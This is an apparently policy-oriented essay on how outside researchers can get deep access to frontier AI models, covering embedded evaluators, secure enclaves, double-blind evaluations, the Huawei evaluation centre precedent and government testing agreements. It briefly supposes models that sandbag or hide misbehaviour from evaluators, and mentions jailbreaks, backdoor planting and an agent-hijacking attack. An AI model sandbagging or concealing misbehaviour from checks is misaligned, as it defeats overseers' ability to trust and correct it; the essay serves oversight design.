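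A locked-down laptop can't stop evaluators from remembering what they see. AI companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA. To limit this risk, OpenAI reviews every member of Transluce's team in advance and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually requires someone who has learned one company's secrets to wait before working for a competitor.

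Anthropic relies more on keeping people apart. Clubic reports that METR's six-person team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers with other Anthropic projects can't see what the team is doing. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when an assessment requires them.

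These rules allow an organisation to work with two developers at once. METR has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so neither company has required it to choose. The restrictions apply to individuals and to what they may tell their colleagues. A large organisation can work under them much more easily than under an outright ban, but METR's Anthropic team still cannot compare findings with METR's staff at OpenAI.

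### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's November terms disappointed many safety researchers. One complaint is that OpenAI decides which employees Apollo's evaluators may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule matters most for an employee who has noticed a problem that managers would rather not discuss, because she couldn't report it to Apollo without her employer knowing.

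Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging tool staff use to discuss their work. Those messages would show disagreements and dropped concerns that a finished safety document may leave out.

The third complaint is about scope. METR may study one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR's October proposal asked for. Apollo may examine only agreed claims about agreed models over agreed periods. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

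The assessors have been fairly open about these limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives, and then to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It also plans to report publicly what it asked for and what it got.

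OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among what they may receive.

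The lack of a settled standard can't by itself explain OpenAI's narrower terms. Anthropic noted in September that none existed, but it gave METR's team much broader access only a month later. OpenAI also had drafts to work from. METR's proposal was a month old, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by a forum of AI evaluators.

A better defence of OpenAI is that it calls this a first phase. Transluce has already agreed with OpenAI on a follow-up in early 2027 that should involve broader and deeper access, though the details are still open. Anthropic's other partners don't have employee-like access yet either. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but also that the terms plainly fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement presents the assessments as part of its commitments under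 the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of late September, and doesn't mention the pledge. That could mean OpenAI is quietly backing away from the pledge, or only that it hasn't finished carrying it out.

### How much a small team can read

Employee-level access also gives researchers a large volume of documents to review. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigate on site. It first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They reported that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

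That experience complicates the case for placement, because more access would not have helped those three people much without more time or more colleagues. If the agents run on the developer's own model, the evaluators would also depend on the kind of system they had come to check, and they might not notice if it hid misbehaviour.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, made a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and would leave much unread. He thought the comparison with bank examiners counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them. Krell based this opinion on his experience auditing large computer systems, and he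 hadn't seen METR's arrangement from the inside.

This objection is weaker against research than against auditing. An auditor who misses one bad training run may give false assurance about the whole company, but a researcher who wants to know how deception arises during training can choose two or three runs and ignore the rest. METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research shows that a narrow question can be manageable. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Anthropic treats that report as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators.

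### Developer staff on loan to the research body

People could also move in the other direction. Ho and colleagues proposed dual appointments, under which a developer's safety researcher would also hold a post at the international body. A national institute could borrow staff in the same way. This is attractive because these people already know what an outsider would spend months finding out. Even Apollo, which argues for outside evaluators, accepts that third parties can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs.

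Neither EFAI nor the British biosecurity lab shows that a frontier developer would lend a safety researcher to a body that studies its models. The engineering help promised to EFAI is for building EFAI's own models and tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic are lending models, but not staff, to the British lab.

A developer would have reason to hesitate before lending a researcher to a safety laboratory. Checkpoints and training data would stay on the company's servers, but the researcher would know the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from the METR team in its own offices. The developer would have to forbid her to talk about it or send someone who knew little. It could more easily lend people who know its testing methods, which are less valuable to a competitor and more useful to the laboratory.

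The research body, for its part, would worry about her loyalty. If the developer went on paying her, she would have a personal interest in the results for its models. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. A body with Anthropic employees on its teams would face a stronger form of the same criticism. It could reduce the problem by having borrowed staff work on general methods or other companies' openly available models, and by keeping them out of any judgment about their employer.

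### What separation would cost a pooled body

The main benefit of a pooled body would be comparing several companies' models, which outsiders have done before with shallower access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a single entry from January 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and work on Chinese models that METR did without the companies' involvement. But the deeper the access, the more a developer has to lose from the comparison, and the more it will want to keep the people who study it away from its rivals.

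Suppose the body wants to study five developers, each with a team of six for four months, the length of Apollo's stay at OpenAI. If the developers let researchers go straight from one company to the next, one team could visit all five in turn. If they required a cooling-off period between visits (the six months in the table is an assumption), the same team could still visit all five, but more slowly. If they refused to let anyone work with two companies, the body would need five separate teams.

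| Rule | Staff needed | Time until all five studies are done | Developers each person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team moves freely | 6 | 20 months | 5 |
| One team, with six months' cooling-off between visits | 6 | 44 months | 5 |
| Five teams, no sharing of people | 30 | 4 months | 1 |

The first and last rows both use 120 person-months of labour, and the separate teams finish sooner, so the ban doesn't waste much work in a single round of studies. But the thirty people each know only one company well, and none of them can compare two from experience. The cooling-off rule preserves that ability to compare, but the team would reach the fifth developer more than three years after it started, and by then its knowledge of the first would be badly out of date.

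Separate teams also require more specialists. If every team of six needs one person who can do interpretability work on very large models, the body has to find five such people. Apollo argued for outside evaluators on the grounds that they could gather rare skills and spread them over several developers, which the ban prevents.

A permanent presence would cost more still. The body would need 30 people on site at any time. If each served for a year and then waited six months before joining a different team, it would have to employ 45. The 15 who were waiting could work on open-weight models. Each developer would also have to provide three employees as escorts, at one for every two visitors.

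The body could still compare results even if its teams couldn't discuss their work with each other. All five teams could run the same experiment, such as a test of whether a certain pattern in a model's activations reveals sandbagging. Each would send back one agreed figure, the share of cases that the method caught, and a central group would compare the five figures. Each team would be following Apollo's idea of inspecting secrets but reporting only conclusions.

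Suppose the method caught nine cases in ten at two developers and only four in ten at the other three. The central group would have found a difference that no single company could have found alone. The cause might lie in the models' architecture or in how each company trained them. But teams at different companies couldn't discuss those details with each other, so the cause, which is the most interesting part of the finding, might remain unknown.

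To explain it, the body would need at least a few people whom all five developers trusted with their secrets, and any one developer could refuse. Developers would be more likely to agree for older models, because a design that a company has already replaced is worth less to its competitors. Older models may be enough for interpretability research. The body could therefore propose keeping the teams strictly separate while a model is current and bringing them together once its developer has retired it.

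## The case for secure enclaves

A remote interface limits how much of a model researchers can see. Researchers placed at the developer can see more, but they work on its premises and terms. In a secure enclave, which is a guarded room or building, they would have access to the whole model, but anything taken out would be checked first. Whether this arrangement would satisfy a developer depends on what it is worried about losing.

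### What developers fear

RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on this subject with Google's sponsorship. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations, involving 39 experts in all. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from Google, METR and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills.

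The report names seven categories of security risk. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak only gets round its safeguards. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. Credential compromise is the theft of an outsider's login, and access persistence means that the login still works after the outsider's project has ended. Both are familiar from ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues also track weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the seven.

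Their matrix rates each risk for each type of access. There are six types according to the summary, but the matrix has eight rows. A rating of "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access.

| What the outsider can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to prompts | Jailbreak |
| Model internals, to read | Model theft, accidental exposure |
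| Model internals, to change | Model manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| The developer's test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside systems connected to the model | Access persistence |
| The computers that run the model | Credential compromise, access persistence |

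Much interpretability research requires reading a model's internals, and both high ratings in that row concern material getting out, which a guarded room is good at preventing. Permission to change internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, but part of the danger is that the altered model reaches users. A researcher who alters a separate copy in a sealed room affects no customers. The room helps least with training data, because a rival would want the data for what it reveals about how the developer works, and a researcher can remember that after leaving.

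These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases don't involve outside researchers. One that does is Meta's release of LLaMA, an early language model, to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't take it back because it had given researchers the file itself. RUSI recommends in its own summary that security concerns should not hold up safety-critical evaluation, which suggests that the list of dangers isn't padded, despite Google's sponsorship.

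How secure an enclave must be depends on who might try to break in. A 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand standard operations by the states best at hacking, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 would take years to reach and require help from governments.

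A developer that has reached level 3 has little reason to place its weights in a building at level 2, since a thief would target that building instead. If the building held several companies' models, a state might well make stealing them a top priority. The research body would then need a higher level of protection than any of the developers it studied.

### A project inside the enclave

When Hurel and colleagues published, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. But Charnock and colleagues list several parts of an enclave that other industries already use routinely, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. These could be combined for white-box research as follows.

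Suppose a scientist suspects that a pattern appears in a model's activations whenever the model sandbags. Before she can test this, security staff must vet her, which may take half a year. Meanwhile, she writes her code at her own desk and tries it on an open-weight model. When it works, she submits it, and staff scan it and transfer it into the enclave over a connection that only lets data in.

On the day, she leaves her phone, watch and laptop in a locker outside. Her workstation is a screen and keyboard with no usable ports. It connects only to the machines that hold the model, so she can't reach the internet. She can read every activation, suppress the pattern she suspects and train a temporary copy of the model further. The machines are in a locked hall that she can't enter.

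The system logs each command under the researcher's name and raises an alarm at unusual ones, such as an attempt to write a large block of weights to a file. Someone has to read those logs, which reveal her hypotheses as plainly as an intervention graph would on a remote interface. The research body's own security officers could read them and pass the developer only the entries that suggest theft.

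Some actions should require two people, ideally one from the developer and one from the research body. These could include loading or deleting weights, switching off the log and raising the limit on exports. Armed forces use the same two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The rule means that a bribed or blackmailed employee needs an accomplice, and if each organisation supplies one of the two people, that accomplice has to work for the other organisation.

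When the researcher finishes, her results stay in the enclave until a reviewer approves their release. She asks to take out one chart and a table of detection rates. The reviewer checks that they don't reveal the model's design and that nobody has hidden other data in the files, then releases them.

### What a limit on outflow can stop

An enclave would also cap the total amount of data that leaves, in case the reviewer misses something. Bau proposed such a cap for remote access, and it is easier to enforce in a building with one exit for data.

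A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. If the enclave lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy the model, even if nobody noticed. Honest research needs far less. Forty scientists who each take out two megabytes of charts and tables use 80 megabytes in total.

A daily export cap of 10 gigabytes seems much too high, because a thief could remove a one-terabyte model in a hundred days, and the programme is meant to last for years. With a daily cap of 100 megabytes, all forty researchers could still export their results, but the theft would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The cap has to apply to the building as a whole. If each researcher had a personal allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, together they could remove the model in two and a half days.

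A cap on how much data leaves the enclave, like a cap on a remote interface, does little to stop someone from training an imitation of the model on its text. A hundred megabytes of plain text is about 17 million words, and a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need more than 1,100 hours to read it. The enclave would therefore also need rules about what kind of material can leave. It might release summary figures freely but allow only short samples of the model's writing.

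Some secrets are small enough for a scientist to memorise. A description of the model's architecture fits on a page, and a prompt that defeats its safeguards may fit in a sentence. She could also remember any clever training method she came across. Full white-box access necessarily reveals some secrets, because anyone who can inspect all the weights can see how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Anthropic withholds this sort of detail from the METR team in its offices.

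An enclave protects files much better than ideas, because people can remember what they learn inside it. The developer's only protection against this is the kind of screening and contracts it would use for visiting evaluators. Hurel and colleagues' measures against capability reconstruction include telling people only what they need to know and barring them by contract from using what they learn to compete.

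### Three possible sites

The enclave could be on the developer's premises, in a national institute or in a building owned by the research body. All three could use the same locks and logs, but different people would control them.

| | Developer's premises | National institute | Research body's own building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards the room and keeps the logs | The developer | One government | The research body |
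| New copies of the weights | None | One from each developer | One from each developer |
| Several developers' models in one place | No | Yes, if they all agree | Yes, if they all agree |
| Who can shut the researchers out | The developer | The host government | The body, or a developer with a right to recall its copy |

A secure enclave would be easiest to start on the developer's premises. OpenAI already has a secure on-site environment for some of its assessors. But the company under study would then decide when researchers could use the enclave, and could watch their work in progress.

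A national institute may have staff with security clearance and can call on its country's intelligence services for protection, which few other organisations could match. But it would answer to only one government. Scientists from the body's other member states would work there as guests, and some might fail the host's vetting because of their nationality.

In its own building, the body could run the same experiment on two companies' models side by side, without having to keep its teams apart as placement might require. But developers would have to hand over their weights, which has little precedent. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its tests secret from the developer.

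The body could run guarded rooms in several countries, away from the weights, each with an encrypted connection to the developer's own machines. This would create no new copy of the weights, and the body would control who entered the rooms and review what they took out. The developer could still cut the connection, and whoever ran the machines could in principle watch every experiment.

### Hiding the tests from the developer as well

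Guards and lockers protect the developer, but researchers also need to keep their tests secret from it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation give both sides, and especially evaluators, too little protection.

One answer is a hardware enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides code and data from the machine's owner. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also makes a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who looks at that memory sees only scrambled data.

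The chip then computes a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave and signs it. A user compares this fingerprint with that of the software she expects to find, and sends her data only if the two match. Trask and colleagues say the enclave protects both privacy and "veracity", meaning that the computer's owner can neither read the data nor secretly run a different program. The owner and the chip's manufacturer could still break this protection by working together.

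In a "double-blind" test, the developer sends its weights into the enclave and the tester sends her questions. Both have approved the program in advance, and only the agreed results come out. Approval is harder when the code may contain trade secrets that either side doesn't want to show the other. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. No operation on the list can send data anywhere.

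OpenMined, whose software PySyft coordinates these steps, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small and long-public model, in place of one of Anthropic's. The test data were five rows from a set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial protected no real secrets, since the model and the questions were both public.

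Two years later, on 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that used real secrets. Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in this way. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks. AVERI's staff held the keys to the prompts and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, on harmful content in Singapore's context.

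#### How large a model it can hold

Trask and colleagues don't give the model's size, but it ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the chip could hold at most 80 billion parameters. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes separate tests of hardware enclaves on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone, with encrypted links between them. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal facts about the model.

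OpenMined's reports on both of its trials cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5 per cent for the slowdown, which neither trial measured. Moving data in and out of the chip can add further delay because the data have to be encrypted on the way. The survey describes one system, PipeLLM, that predicts which data the chip will need next and encrypts them ahead of time. Charnock and colleagues judge that privacy tools of this sort must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

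#### How much trust it still takes

In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, rented out the computers and ran the service that verified the enclave's signed fingerprint. The scheme is supposed to protect a tester from whoever runs the computers, but here that was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Some of Google's code also proved too hard to replace with open software, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew about both weaknesses and accepted the arrangement, and Trask and colleagues report them and plan to work on them. An independent cloud provider and an independent verification service would remove much of the problem, if Google were willing to send its weights to that provider.

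#### Whether it suits research

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so two organisations can approve the program once and run it. But research on a model's internals proceeds in small steps, each depending on the one before. If a scientist tried 20 variations in a day and each took about 27 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 trial, the approvals alone would take about nine hours. Practice and better software would shorten that. The two sides could also approve a whole class of experiments at once, such as those that read activations from named layers and return only an average.

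White-box research also limits how much of a model an enclave can keep secret. A benchmark can return a single score, but a scientist studying activations has to see some of them, and each one reveals a little about the model. In the 2024 trial, both sides could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined hoped to hide such details later, perhaps with NNsight, a library for remote experiments on a model's internals.

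The two sorts of enclave could work together. A developer could send its weights in encrypted form to the research body's building, where only approved chips could unlock them. Neither a burglar who stole the disks nor the body's own staff could then get a usable copy. That would answer part of the objection to the third site, but researchers have broken earlier hardware enclaves, and chips are harder to protect in a building full of experts with physical access to them than in a distant data center.

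### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain has run something similar for telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, because Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, was supplying parts of the country's critical networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, whose engineers examined Huawei's products, including the source code, for security flaws.

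*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes several safeguards against Huawei's influence over the centre. All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Vetting typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence. The NCSC was supposed to have sole discretion over which products the centre analysed, though the board complained that a contractual matter had limited this during 2020.

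The centre found serious problems, and the board published them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated", but the *2018 Annual Report* could "only provide limited assurance" of that. The 2019 report repeated the warning but did not blame Chinese state interference for the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A year later the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. In 2020 the centre produced 30 reports with a staff of 39, and the board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. All the board's members, including Huawei's own executive, agreed to that report.

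Huawei's example shows that a company can own a laboratory that repeatedly publishes unfavourable findings about it, provided that a government sets the laboratory's programme and vets its staff. This is encouraging for a research body that would depend on developers' help. However, Huawei had an unusual reason to accept the arrangement, because it wanted to keep selling to British networks.

In 2018 the centre could not establish whether the software it had examined was the software running in those networks. It held Huawei's source code, but the equipment runs a binary, the working program built from that code. To check that the two corresponded, the centre had to build the binary itself and compare it with the installed one. The NCSC wanted this check for every version in use, but Huawei's process didn't reliably produce the same binary twice, according to Commsrisk, a telecoms news site.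 Capacity Media reported that Huawei also had poor control over other companies' software in its products. By the end of 2020 the board reported progress on matching the binaries.

An AI enclave would face the same problem. A scientist might study a set of weights for a year and then learn that the developer had been serving customers a different version. Checking the weights alone is easier than the check was for Huawei, because comparing short fingerprints is enough to show whether two files match. But someone trustworthy has to fingerprint the version in service. A hardware enclave on the developer's own servers could do this, since its signed fingerprint could cover the weights as well as the code. The filters and standing instructions around the model would need to be checked the same way.

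### How statistical agencies run their rooms

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are a gentler precedent. The Census Bureau and its partner agencies hold detailed records on people and businesses that the law forbids them to publish. Researchers propose a project, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking the oath can lead to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine or both. They then work in one of about 30 guarded rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks, using terminals that store nothing because the records stay on central servers. Trained staff check each table before it can be taken out. Drug companies have used a less strict version for clinical trial data, which outside researchers can view over a locked remote connection.

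This is the arrangement described above, with many rooms and one store of data. It has worked for ordinary academic research for decades, which shows that scientists will accept considerable inconvenience for data they can't get elsewhere.

Reviewing exports would be harder for AI research than for official statistics. A statistical agency must ensure that nobody can identify a person or a firm from a published table, and its staff can apply settled rules, for example that a figure must rest on more than a handful of people. There is no equally clear rule for deciding when a chart of activations gives away a trade secret. A developer reviewing a study of its own model would also have a commercial interest in whether the findings were flattering, whereas a statistical agency has no such interest in an economist's findings. The research body would need a written list of what counted as secret,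 agreed before the work began, and a reviewer who was neither the developer's employee nor a member of the research team.

### What an enclave would cost

The most obvious drawback is lost time. A scientist can see her results inside the room as soon as the machine produces them, so the review doesn't slow the experiments much, but it does slow the other work around them. She can't send a puzzling graph to a colleague abroad or look up a paper while she works, and she can't use the AI assistants that now write much of the code in this field unless the enclave has its own.

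On a developer's premises, the body could borrow computers that already hold the model, but in its own building it would have to buy them and replace them as models grew. The 13 chips for a trillion-parameter model are enough only to load it, so keeping one such model from each of five developers loaded at once would take 65 chips before any experiments. Training one of these models further by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total, which would require 200 chips. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need far fewer.

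Every new copy of the weights also needs its own guards, administrators and repairs. Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely watched systems, and the body's building would add one more. A break-in at the shared building might lose five companies' models, rather than the one that would be lost at a single developer. A developer would have to consider its competitors' weights as well as its own, because an attacker who came for one company's model would find the others there too.

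People may be harder to find than chips. The Huawei centre needed engineers who could find flaws in complicated equipment, were willing to work in a closed building in Banbury and could pass the vetting. At the end of 2020 it had 39 of the 40 it had budgeted for, but the board expected trouble hiring more because private employers wanted the same skills. A safety research body would need interpretability researchers willing to work under similar conditions, and would compete for them with the developers whose models it wanted to study.

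## Access by negotiated agreement

Wherever the researchers work, they need the developer to give them access. Ho and colleagues expect the research body to arrange this by contract, as METR and Apollo did. A contract can take effect as soon as both parties sign it, without new legislation. It can also name the exact tools a team needs, which is hard to do in a law that covers every company. National governments have relied on voluntary agreements since 2024, and their experience is the best guide to what a group of governments could expect.

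### What the national institutes have obtained

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test each company's major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch, and published reports on both. The Trump administration then renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

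On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

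NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described all this in a few paragraphs without reproducing the contracts. Its account doesn't show how long CAISI gets with each model or how either side can end the arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

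Britain has been somewhat more open. The government published its non-binding July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. That December, Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The company promised to share proprietary models and data, publish jointly, and work with the institute on questions such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The partnership is closer to what a pooled body would need than a testing agreement is, because it covers research questions as well as models.

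OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of what such agreements yield. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built new test configurations in response to the institute's findings. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain parts of its classifiers.

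CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

It is hard to imagine a statute requiring a company to disable its ban system for one named team and rebuild the test setup as the work went on. But OpenAI wrote this account itself, and both projects gave the company expert help with problems it already wanted to solve. The account lists deep access to safeguards but doesn't mention weights or training data. A scientist studying whether OpenAI's training methods make models deceptive would have to ask for much more access, and OpenAI would have less to gain from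 the findings.

Testing under these agreements can be quick. Farrell (2026) points out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, but objects that the institute had no power to act on its findings.

In the United States, the arrangements have become less open over the year. Trump signed an executive order in June with a 30-day review period for new models, after industry objected to the 90 days proposed in a draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Officials completed a framework for these voluntary reviews by 1 August, but the White House wouldn't tell Semafor whether it would publish the framework (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

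By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government can therefore have excellent access to unreleased models without other countries or the public learning anything from it.

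### The White House accord

The broadest current voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should monitor those models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside assessor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

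The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. The companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". They also promise to meet to establish standards, and accept that it may make sense to later make these steps law.

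Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The administration hasn't said how it will check that companies comply. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does, however, have an agreement with CAISI.

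Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also didn't agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing.

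This vagueness could help the research body. The quoted wording would allow a developer to choose an international organisation as its outside evaluator. Taken literally, the evaluator's work would be limited to checking whether a company's controls function and would not include studying why models misbehave. But the November placements that OpenAI links to the accord include Goodfire's interpretability work, so at least one signatory reads the clause broadly enough to cover something close to research, though it could read it more narrowly next year.

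### What the contract would have to settle

An agreement between a developer and the research body would need at least eight clauses. The two sides would initially disagree on most of them.

| Clause | What the developer would want | What the research body would want |
|---|---|---|
| Models and period | One named model for a few months | Every frontier model, including later and retired ones, for years |
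| Permitted experiments | A list of approved experiments | Freedom to try anything the contract doesn't forbid |
| Inventions | Ownership, or at least free use, of anything its model helped produce | Methods that anyone may use |
| Confidentiality | Secrecy for everything it hasn't released | A short list of secrets, with expiry dates |
| Leaks | Full compensation | A limit on what it could have to pay |
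| Harmful findings | Private notice and time to fix the problem | Freedom to warn governments and other developers |
| Suspension | The right to cut access at once | Written reasons, a time limit and the return of unfinished work |
| Disputes | Its home courts | A neutral forum |

A standing agreement of perhaps five years could include a list of models, with each new model added a fixed time after release unless the developer objected in writing. Requests to run experiments would also need a deadline, because a slow answer can stop a project just as a refusal can. If the developer hadn't replied within, say, ten working days, the contract could treat the request as approved.

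An agreement could divide the rights to an invention between the research body and the developer. If a scientist finds a way to detect sandbagging from a model's activations, the method may work on any model, while the detector she trained works only on the model she studied. The body could keep the method and license it free to everyone, and the developer could keep the detector. A discovery that makes models cheaper to train is a harder case, because the developer would want to keep it from rivals and a safety body might not want to publish it either.

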